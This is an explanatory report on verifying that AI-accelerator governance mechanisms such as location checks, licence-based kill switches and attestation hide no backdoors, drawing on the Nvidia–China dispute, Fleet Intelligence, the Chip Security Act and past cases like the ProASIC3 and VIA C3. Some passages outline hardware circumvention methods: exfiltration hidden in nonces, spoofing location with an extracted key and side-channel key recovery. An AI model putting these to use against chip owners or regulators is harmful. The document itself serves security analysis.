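# Verifying that AI chip governance hardware contains no hidden capabilities

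## Governance mechanisms in AI chips and what could be hidden in them

AI accelerators are the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but once a chip has left the exporter, neither the seller nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to know who holds it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre for an inspection, and shipped them to China afterwards.

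Cases like this are one reason researchers and legislators have proposed governance mechanisms, which are functions in a chip's hardware or firmware that report on or restrict the chip's use on behalf of a regulator, a treaty partner or the maker. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a chip's own control processors. Some proposals are close to use. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location verification technology, and a House committee passed a Chip Security Act in March 2026.

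Suppose that a foreign operator buys 10,000 AI accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an Nvidia H100 costs $30,000, and at that price the order comes to $300 million. The maker has declared two governance mechanisms: a responder that lets a regulator check roughly where each chip is, and a licence check that stops a chip whose licence has run out. The operator accepts both, but before it connects the chips to a data centre that holds its own models and its customers' data, it wants to know whether the mechanisms do anything else.

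### Three declared mechanisms

A location responder lets a server limit how far away a chip can be by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a private key stored inside the chip, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is distant, because network congestion can also cause delays. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

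*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a circuit-level design for the licence check, in which thousands of small circuits called security blocks are scattered across each chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of a data packet, and keeps a counter called the usage allowance. The counter starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block lets through. The block stops the operation whenever the counter is at zero.

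To raise the counter, the block generates a 128-bit nonce, a random number used only once. The owner sends the nonce to the chip's authoriser, who signs it with a private key. The signed reply is the licence. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the silicon and, if the signature is valid, adds a fixed amount to the counter. An old licence can't be reused because the next nonce will differ. Petrie chose this dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is shielded and offline in an unknown place. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking the signature, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari describes a milder scheme from RAND that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance.

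Attestation produces signed evidence of what a chip is and what it is running. In the H100, it starts from a root of trust, a small block of hardware and keys that checks everything else the chip loads. Nvidia fuses the keys onto the chip at manufacture. When the chip starts, secure boot rejects any firmware without an approved signature. The chip then computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the firmware it has loaded and signs them, and a verifier compares them with reference values. These steps identify the firmware. Attesting to a workload, such as showing that a given model came from given code and training data, requires another layer of software that logs activity and signs certificates about it. Baker and colleagues sketch such a layer and point to a limited open-source version. Ansari judges that attestation on AI accelerators still needs research before a regulator could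 rely on it.

### Hidden capabilities, and things that resemble them

A hidden capability is a function in the chip that someone can use but that the maker did not declare to the buyer. The operator in the example has three to worry about.

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable or slow a chip. The licence check is a declared kill switch. A hidden kill switch would act on a signal or date that the maker never disclosed, and could stop a chip even if its licence was valid.

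An exfiltration path is a route by which a chip can send its owner's data to an outsider. CNAS cites the National Security Agency's Clipper chip as the precedent. The chip was designed to secure communications and had a built-in way for officials to access private data.

A tracker reports a chip's location or identity to someone the buyer was not told about, or in more detail than the maker declared. For example, the maker may declare that the responder reports the chip's distance from a server, but a tracker might also report which other chips share the same rack.

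Declared mechanisms can conceal hidden ones. Petrie requires that nobody can use the security blocks to stop legitimate work or secretly send data out, and he concedes that the nonces, about 10 kB of output, may worry the owners of isolated data centres. The worry is justified because a nonce has to look random, and encrypted data looks random too. If part of the output were a customer's secrets, encrypted under a key that the maker holds, the authoriser could sign it and the licence would work as usual. If the 10 kB is one chip's output, a single round of licensing for 10,000 chips sends out 100 MB. A large model would take a very long time to leak at that rate, but an encryption key of a few dozen bytes would fit easily in the output of one chip.

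A backdoor is a hidden capability put in by the designer or with the designer's knowledge, but an unintended bug can give an outsider the same access. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Examining a circuit does not reveal whether a flaw was deliberate. According to *Design for Assurance* (2023), a paper on finding malicious logic in bought-in designs, no strict line separates such logic from a design flaw that tests rarely reach. A designer who wanted deniability would presumably write a backdoor that looks like a mistake. Whether a flaw was deliberate matters a great deal to a treaty body but less to the operator, since an outsider can get in either way.

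Chipmakers build in test circuits to examine a chip's internal state as it comes off the production line, and the buyer may never hear of them. These circuits are harmless if the maker disables them before shipping, but if someone with the right key can still access them, they are a hidden capability, whatever their original purpose. A designer who knowingly leaves them accessible without telling the buyer has made a backdoor.

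A declared function can also be put to a new use. The H100 has counters that track operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. They exist for debugging, but Ansari reports a RAND suggestion that governments could adapt them to meter AI training. In the example, the maker declares the licence check as a measure against smuggling, and two years later a government withholds licences from a lawful owner during a trade dispute. The chip is exactly as described, so examining the silicon would not have revealed this risk. It would have helped to know who holds the signing key and how many parties must agree before licences stop.

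Some proposed mechanisms are designed to change after sale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor placed beside the AI chip, with rules that can be updated. This processor could block the chip if the owner does not install a firmware update about every three months. A declaration made on the day of sale would then cover only the first set of rules.

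### From specification to update

A chip begins as a specification, a document that lists what the chip must do. The designer decides what goes into it and which parts buyers see. A malicious designer can include a function without declaring it to buyers, and does not need to hide it from its own engineers, who build and test it like any other function in the internal specification.

Engineers then describe the chip's behaviour in register-transfer level (RTL) code. Much of this code comes in ready-made blocks from outside vendors, and *Design for Assurance* considers vendors who slip undocumented functions into their products. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) adds outside firms hired for part of the design, disloyal employees and compromised design tools as threats. Any of these could insert a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit change with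 a trigger that activates it and a payload that does the harm.

Software tools turn the RTL into a netlist, which lists the chip's gates and the wires between them. Contractors may add the test circuitry, and *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) treats them as possible attackers because they have access to the whole design. The next step produces the layout, the physical shapes that the factory will print. Someone could add circuitry at this step that is not in the netlist, so Baker and colleagues want a check that the layout matches the netlist and that nobody has added extra analogue circuitry.

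The foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, receives the complete layout. To add a circuit, an attacker there has to find empty space for it, connect it to the part under attack and route its wires before the production deadline. *T-TER* (2019), which proposes a defence against such additions, rules out a full redesign by the foundry because there isn't enough time. The silicon dies then go to packaging, where workers mount them and their connections in a housing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one die could be swapped for another inside the package. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) warns that attackers can also edit a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam during packaging and distribution.

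Finally, the maker loads keys and firmware. Some of the firmware is in read-only memory, and nobody can change it afterwards. The rest can change with every update, and the chip accepts updates because the maker has signed them. An inspection at delivery therefore cannot establish what firmware the 10,000 accelerators will be running a year later.

### When the designer is the suspect

Most research on hardware trojans assumes that the attacker is at the factory. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) and *T-TER* both assume that every step except fabrication is trustworthy. Research focuses on fabrication because leading-edge factories cost so much that most chip companies, and even states, have to use someone else's. In 2005, the US government named the untrusted foundry as the supply chain's most significant weakness. Other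 work considers attackers on the design side. *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) includes an attacker inside the design house, but that attacker is working against an honest employer who would want to catch him.

The operator of the 10,000 accelerators has no such ally, because it suspects the design company itself, possibly acting on its government's orders. A defender who worries about the foundry can compare the finished chip with the intended layout, or with a golden chip, a specimen known to be clean. If the backdoor is in the design, the intended layout and every specimen contain it, so neither comparison can reveal it. The operator does have the advantage that any single chip holds all the evidence, so it need not search for one bad chip in a thousand, but the evidence is hard to recognise.

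Baker and colleagues examine the problems that arise when the party suspected of hiding capabilities in a chip is its designer, who also writes the documentation and holds the signing keys. There must be a way to stop the designer from abusing its authority to sign firmware updates. The designer also supplies the reference values for attestation, so the two sides may have to produce them together. The performance figures could be false. Showing that a chip matches its published design is not enough, because the design itself may contain the backdoor. Even a well-studied open-source root of trust might be a decoy, with a different component actually performing its function. Baker and colleagues think these problems may be soluble, but they found that, as of early 2025, most of the research challenges they list were getting little or no attention. Several of the security experts they interviewed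 said that the scenario differed from the ones they usually plan for.

Suspecting the designer does not rule out other companies in the supply chain. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of how severe a threat becomes when adversaries at different stages work together. A government that could pressure a chip designer could perhaps also pressure the packaging firm.

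### Proving that nothing else is there

The operator can confirm the declared functions in an afternoon by sending the responder a challenge and timing the reply, then letting a licence lapse and checking that the chip stops. Each of these tests has a known input and an expected result. No such test can show that the chip has no other functions, because that claim covers every input the chip could receive in every state it could be in.

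Some arithmetic gives the scale. The simplest trigger is a set of gates that fires when one particular combination of N bits appears on N wires, so a tester without inside knowledge faces 2^N combinations. Let all 10,000 accelerators try a billion combinations a second each. A 64-bit trigger would fall in about three weeks, provided that the testers knew which wires mattered and noticed the payload when it fired. Now let the trigger wait for two particular 64-bit values in a row. The search takes around 10^18 years. A sequential trigger of this kind needs only a few more gates and some memory elements. (In later chapters of the hardware-security literature, researchers build such trojans and set their colleagues to find them.)

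Reading the circuit avoids the guesswork of testing, but there is a lot to read. One of Petrie's security blocks, a complete licence checker with its own cryptography, occupies half a millionth of an H100. A hidden kill switch could be much smaller, because it doesn't need to verify signatures. Chipmakers struggle even with the easier task of showing that a design does what they intended, although they have the source code and want to find the errors. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites industry reports that this checking may take 80% of the design effort, and that the share of chips that work at the first attempt is the lowest since 2004.

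The operator can make the narrower claim that only declared traffic left the building. If the building is otherwise sealed, this claim covers a known set of cables, rather than every state of 80 billion transistors, as a claim that the chips contain no exfiltration path would. Cankaya and colleagues take this approach for data centres under a treaty, and design their monitoring equipment so that neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design or fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The narrower claim is useful, but it covers only what leaves the building. It doesn't rule out a kill switch inside a chip that counts clock cycles until a set date.

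## What makers and governments have said

Before testing anything, the operator of the 10,000 accelerators can ask the maker whether the chips contain a hidden capability. The answer is easy to get but is weak evidence, because an honest maker and a dishonest one would both say no. Suppose the operator initially sees a 5% chance of a backdoor, and expects a denial 99% of the time from a maker without a backdoor and 95% of the time from a maker with one. A denial should then lower its estimate only to 4.8%. An accusation from a rival government is just as weak if that government would have made it whether or not a backdoor existed.

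Statements are more useful as evidence when they go against the speaker's interest or are precise enough for others to check. Only a few of the statements made in the public dispute over Nvidia's chips between July 2025 and December 2026 met either condition.

### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for China to fit within US export limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it there, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. In July the company said sales would resume because the government had promised to lift the restriction. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called "backdoor security risks" in the chip.

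According to TRT World (2025), the Chinese regulator said that serious security issues in Nvidia's chips had come to light and that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down chips was mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit "relevant supporting documentation", citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

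The regulator was right about the lawmakers, but this does little to support its accusation. Members of Congress introduced a bill in May 2025 to require location checks, which suggests they did not think exported chips were already being checked. Only the remark about experts concerns what is in the chips, and in the statement TRT World quoted, the regulator did not name the experts or point to any circuit, firmware or suspicious traffic.

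"Mature technology" is also ambiguous. An engineer who says that Nvidia has the technology to locate its chips may mean only that the company could build a location check from parts it already has, such as the signing keys in an H100, not that the H20 contains a finished tracker that somebody in the United States can use.

The request for documents was just as vague. Either a lawyer's letter or the chip's complete RTL and firmware source code would count as supporting documentation, but only the RTL and source code would let the regulator's engineers look for a backdoor. In December 2025, TRT World still reported that the regulator had questioned whether such features could serve as backdoors and that Nvidia denied it.

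China's regulator may have had better evidence than it published. Governments often keep technical findings secret to protect a source or to exploit a flaw themselves. But China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so the regulator had a reason to raise doubts about the H20 even if it had found nothing. A foreign operator can't tell which is true without seeing the evidence.

### Nvidia's denial and its argument

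Nvidia responded about a week later with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its GPUs, the chips it sells as AI accelerators, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily (2025) covered the post on 7 August.

Most of Nvidia's post argues that chips should not have a built-in control that can disable them. Nvidia calls such a control a single point of failure, because anyone who learns to operate it can disable all the chips at once, including those in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. The owner can't remove the control, and the maker can't repair it after sale. Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, in which researchers found serious flaws, and predicts that buyers would stop trusting American technology. It rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because the phone's owner chooses and controls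 that feature.

This is a good argument against a secret switch that obeys a single command. It applies less well to a declared licence check like the one Petrie proposes, where the chip stops when licences stop arriving. A thief who stole the authoriser's key could keep chips running but could not switch them off. That would require destroying the key or preventing the authoriser from issuing licences. This is still a serious single point of failure, but buyers would know about it and could plan for it, perhaps by insisting on several authorisers in different countries.

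Even a sound argument that backdoors are a bad idea is poor evidence that a chip has none. Governments have asked for bad designs before, including the one Nvidia cites as an example. Nvidia's post recommends "independent validation" as part of good security practice, but the company did not name an outside laboratory that had validated its denial.

Nvidia's denial is also narrowly worded. The company describes the proposals it opposes as hardware kill switches or built-in controls that disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. The operator needs a broader promise, such as "no message, date or firmware update from anyone but the owner can stop or slow this chip". Nvidia could not safely promise that about any chip that accepts its signed firmware, because a future update could contain almost anything.

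The denial could also be sincere but wrong. A designer's executives may not know about a function that an outside vendor hid in a purchased block of RTL, and the few employees who know about a government's request may be under orders to keep it secret.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Four months after the denial, Nvidia announced a monitoring service it now calls Fleet Intelligence. It described the service as opt-in software that let customers track their GPUs' power use, temperature and errors. It repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors, and added that they had no "hardware tracking technology". Nvidia did not mention export controls in the announcement.

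An Nvidia official told reporters that the software could also estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers that Nvidia runs. According to TRT World, Nvidia had demonstrated this privately and expected to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, while exploring ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The H20 is a Hopper chip, so on this account Nvidia had not finished a location service for it in December, although the Chinese regulator had called the technology mature in July. This is slightly better evidence than the denial, because lawmakers in Washington were demanding location checks, which gave Nvidia a reason to claim support for more chips. But it concerns only the declared service, and a secret tracker could exist alongside it.

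Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. Nvidia says customers install an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The readings cover the server, its GPUs, the links between them and the network. They include power, temperature, how busy each GPU is, memory errors, and driver and firmware versions. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data and can't change the server's settings. The company also gathers anonymous fault data from all its customers' machines and plans to use it to predict failures.

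This information could reveal much about the customer's business, even though none of it is the customer's data in the ordinary sense. For example, a few thousand GPUs that run at full power for two months and then go idle have probably been training a large model.

On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the agent also handles attestation. It sends the GPU's signed firmware measurements to a service that Nvidia runs, which checks them against Nvidia's own reference values and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks.

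If a GPU passes the check, the customer knows it is running the firmware that Nvidia intended. The check can catch tampering by a thief or a dishonest data-centre technician. It would not reveal a backdoor that Nvidia itself had put in the firmware, because every chip would still pass.

### How the service estimates location

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server readings and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. The timing works as it does for the location responder. A 3-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore puts the chip within 450 km of that server, which rules out mainland China. A quick reply to a second server in Kuala Lumpur would confine the chip to the area within range of both servers.

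These circles are upper limits, and the true distance is usually much shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, seldom follow a straight line, and are delayed at every router. To get a best estimate, a service has to compare each delay with delays from machines at known positions. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. In fibre, a round-trip timing error of a third of a millisecond can shift the estimate that far. The method therefore can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it doesn't show who is using a chip.

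Location checks also depend on attestation, because without a signature from the chip, a fast reply shows only that some computer is near the server. Fleet Intelligence doesn't support attestation on Hopper, even though Hopper chips such as the H100 can attest to their firmware in other ways. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. They could, for example, extract a chip's key and give it to a decoy near the server.

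### The parts a buyer can inspect

Nvidia has published the agent's source code. A customer can have the agent write sample output to a local file before it sends anything out, and can also record the agent's network traffic and compare it with the code. A thorough customer would also need to confirm that the program on its servers was built from the published source, which is the purpose of reproducible builds.

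Outsiders can't inspect the cloud service this way. Customers see the dashboard, but they can't learn from the published code what else Nvidia works out from the readings, how long it keeps the timing records, or which officials can ask for them. For that information, they have to rely on contracts and Nvidia's word.

The chip's firmware is a bigger gap. The agent runs on the server's main processor and relays numbers from the GPU and its driver. If the firmware had its own way to exfiltrate data, such as a pattern hidden in network traffic, the customer could not find it by reading the agent's source code. Publishing that code is still useful because it shows the customer exactly how one channel works. But the agent was already the easiest part to control, since the customer could run it in isolation, block its connections or uninstall it.

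### From an option to a condition of sale

Not every customer remained free to uninstall the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, said that as a first step, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Elsewhere the service remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used it.

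On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim export rule aimed at a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

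On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US "neoclouds", companies whose business is renting out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, who said that if promising to install the tool would help to get export approvals, "by all means, we're going to do it". Buyers may therefore have little choice even before a requirement takes effect.

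Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a figure no outsider has checked. Voltgrid News noted that the company had not given a start date, listed the chips covered or said what would happen to a provider that refused. Nvidia also had not said whether it would share data with the Commerce Department outside formal audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no published penalties.

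Within a year, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence went from a dashboard for spotting overheated chips to a condition of sale for some buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in prepared testimony on 3 December that it was a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Fleet Intelligence's agent may have changed very little over that year. A buyer who studied the agent's code in May 2026 could have learned exactly what it sent without foreseeing that Nvidia would make it compulsory in November.

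The same hearing showed how much depends on a statement's exact scope. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, is under investigation over suspected smuggling, and it denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware had earlier quoted Huang as saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. At the hearing, Huang said that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and that chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months before being installed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that he told senators Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed did not want it to check every box. Both statements can be true if Nvidia counted only installed GPUs, but anyone who had heard only the earlier one would have thought that Nvidia had seen all of Megaspeed's GPUs.

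Huang also conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. His concession deserves more weight than most of the company's statements because it strengthens the case for laws that could restrict Nvidia's sales.

### The Chip Security Act

The main bill on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to make exporters secure advanced chips against diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central clauses of the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. They define a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and periodic visits by auditors. Commerce would choose among these, so the Act could lead to a new function in the chip or only to visits by auditors.

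Commerce would have one year from enactment to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill of May 2025. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. Rehman objects that this timetable is far too slow and that smugglers could prepare for inspections at regular intervals.

Buyers have a different reason to worry, because the clauses Rehman quotes oblige Commerce to write a rule requiring a report to the government whenever a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has been kept from prohibited recipients. The clauses neither give buyers a right to learn how the mechanism works nor require an independent laboratory to examine it.

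The required reports could even hinder an examination, because they must cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" a mechanism. An operator that sends malformed challenges to its location responder, or destroys a few chips by delayering them, may be looking for a backdoor, but US officials could suspect it of preparing to smuggle chips. The Commerce Department could avoid the problem by exempting chips that a buyer has registered for testing.

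Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 4 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Senate version already contained the Act and two other measures on chip exports, and that the White House had not endorsed them.

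Support grew over the following weeks. Lau and colleagues reported that the House Speaker and the Democratic leader both favoured adding chip restrictions to the final bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Politico reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate at the Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

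### Whether Nvidia can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, raised the industry's main technical objection, calling the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he said that the representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

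Foster has a stake in the matter and is describing unrecorded conversations, but his account fits what Nvidia did afterwards. Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia announced a requirement that customers run a location tool, so it presumably thinks some form of location checking works. The association's word "untested" is better supported, since nobody outside Nvidia has published a trial of Fleet Intelligence against people trying to fool it.

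In Foster's account, "We can do this" is a statement about what Nvidia could build, so it doesn't support the Chinese regulator. The statement would be true even if Nvidia's chips contained no tracker, provided they had a signing key and could run new software.

### A chip that can be located but not switched off

Nvidia says that its chips have no kill switches and that customers can prove where the chips are. Both claims can be true, although critics see a contradiction. Locating a chip requires it to answer a message, while disabling it requires some part of the chip to obey a command or to stop when a command fails to arrive. For example, the delays in a laptop's replies to network messages reveal roughly where it is, but those replies don't let the sender turn it off.

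Nvidia can also defend the phrase "no hardware tracking technology". Nvidia says the chip supplies only an identity and a signature, while software that the customer installs handles everything else, including sending readings to Nvidia's servers. If the customer removes the software, the servers stop receiving readings. Nvidia discloses the function, so it isn't a hidden capability, and anyone can read the software's code.

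A sceptical buyer would reply that a location check and a licence check need most of the same parts. To locate a chip reliably, Nvidia needs a key inside it, firmware that outsiders can't alter and a server that records which chips have responded. A licence check needs all of these, plus a rule that the chip slows down or stops if it doesn't receive approval from the server. If the chip's firmware can enforce that rule, Nvidia could add it after sale in an update signed by the company. Foster has said that he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

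The buyer can also use Nvidia's own argument to object to Fleet Intelligence. In August 2025, Nvidia distinguished acceptable software from a backdoor by whether the user knows about it, consents to it and controls it. Foreign neoclouds know about Fleet Intelligence, but Nvidia has announced that it will no longer let them decide whether to use it. Nvidia might answer that a provider can still buy another company's chips, though that may not seem like a practical alternative for the largest AI systems.

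On the public evidence, the two claims are compatible, and the sceptic is right that Nvidia promises less than it seems to when it says there is "no kill switch". That statement describes the chip as sold, but the operator needs to know how later firmware and laws could change it. Neither Nvidia's denial nor China's accusation addresses this.

These statements give the operator claims to test. Nvidia has said that the agent is read-only, that it sends only machine data, and that the hardware has no means of tracking. If the operator recorded one undeclared packet leaving a GPU with the agent uninstalled, it would have strong grounds to doubt the claim about tracking, but recording none for a year would not prove that claim.

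## Undeclared functions found in chips already sold

Outside researchers have several times found powerful functions, unknown to most buyers, in chips that had been on sale for years. Four well-documented cases involve a programmable chip for military and industrial equipment, a low-power PC processor, Apple's phone chips and a cheap wireless microcontroller. None of these is an AI accelerator, but accelerators also have test and debug circuits. In all four cases, people without the maker's design files worked out what the function could do, but they did not establish that the maker meant any harm.

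### A second key in the ProASIC3

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip that its buyer configures by loading a circuit design into it. Actel designed one called the ProASIC3 in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. The loaded design is often a trade secret, so Actel promised that nobody could read it back "via JTAG or any other method". JTAG is the standard test port on most chips.

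Seven years after the launch, Skorobogatov and Woods showed in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012) that the promise was false. Actel had not published the test port's commands, but its free design software produced programming files that revealed the ones used in ordinary operations. The researchers tried the remaining commands and found that many had an associated data register. Some of these registers held values that differed from chip to chip and that the researchers could not overwrite, which suggested that the factory had set and locked them.

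To learn what the unknown commands did, the researchers measured the chip's power use, which varies slightly with the data it is handling. One command required a 128-bit key, which the chip protected as heavily as the owner's passcode. With ordinary equipment, a guess would visibly change the power use only if 32 bits in a row were right. Each guess would take about 15 seconds to measure, so trying all 2^32 combinations would take about 2,000 years. A more sensitive method, patented by Woods's company, Quo Vadis Labs, recovered the key in about a day.

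The key unlocked many of the undocumented functions, including one that read out the buyer's circuit. Skorobogatov and Woods found the same access in other Actel product lines. This access was part of the silicon, so no update could remove it.

Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that the researchers had found an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. The company said it disabled the facility in every chip it shipped, and that on a chip the customer had programmed, only the customer's passcode could open it. According to Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree*, the researchers answered that customers had to set a special fuse to get the full protection, that the company didn't tell them about the fuse, and that their method could recover the passcode in hours anyway. Microsemi said it could not confirm the attack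 without the researchers' equipment. SecurityWeek asked what type of device the researchers had tested, which Microsemi's reply had left open.

Skorobogatov and Woods called the backdoor deliberate because files in Actel's design software referred to it and because it was part of the chip's security scheme. The files are good evidence that engineers built the function on purpose. But engineers would also build a test facility on purpose, and the files don't show that anyone meant this one to give access to customers' designs. Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had confirmed it was the factory test interface. It was still a backdoor if Actel knew that it worked after sale and didn't disclose it. The two sides never settled that point, and both had something to gain. Microsemi was selling the chips for critical equipment, and Skorobogatov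 had been asking governments to fund more scanning.

An early draft leaked in May 2012, and within days some blogs reported that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors in American chips. Skorobogatov objected that the paper made no such claim. The paper had identified an undeclared function but not who was responsible for it.

### The alternate instructions in the VIA C3

The VIA C3 is a low-power processor used in cash machines, shop tills, industrial controllers and some PCs. Like other x86 processors, it runs ordinary programs with limited privileges and gives full control only to the core of the operating system. *GOD MODE unlocked* (Domas, 2018) describes a way for an ordinary program to take full control.

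Domas couldn't find a developer's manual, so he began with patents. He inferred from them that the chip contained a second, smaller core, and that one bit in a control register would switch it on. He tested every possible register address and found 1,300 registers. Registers that do similar jobs take about the same time to read, so he used timing to pick out 43 that were unlike their neighbours. Those 43 registers held 2,752 bits in total.

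Domas had a program that could search the processor for unknown instructions in about a day, but repeating the search for each bit would have taken more than seven years. He wired a relay to the computer's power switch and had a second computer flip the bits one at a time, restarting the machine after each crash. After a week he knew which bits were safe to set. He set them all together and ran the search once. It found exactly one new instruction, which started the hidden mode.

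He still didn't know the second core's instruction set, so he had seven computers run random instructions for three weeks and record what each one changed. This produced about 2.3 million before-and-after records. His software sorted these into recognisable operations, such as additions and memory writes, and he used those operations to build the working attack.

Computing's *Security researcher claims Via C3 x86 CPUs contain hidden 'God mode'* reported that critics suggested VIA had fully documented the feature. They were largely right. In an appendix to the chip's datasheet, VIA (2004) described an "alternate instruction set" that let programs at any protection level use privileged functions and bypass memory checks. VIA explained how to switch the mode on and enter it, but left out the instructions themselves and told anyone with a "justified need" for them to contact a representative.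 Domas spent weeks discovering much of what he could have learned from the appendix in minutes.

VIA did not clearly disclose that the mode was already on in some machines. The datasheet lists the switch as off by default but warns that factory settings can vary between versions. Wagenseil's *Hacker Finds Hidden 'God Mode' on Old x86 CPUs* reported that Domas found the mode already on in some C3 processors. On those, an attacker could start without any privileges. Domas wrote that he believed VIA had created the function in good faith and left it enabled by accident.

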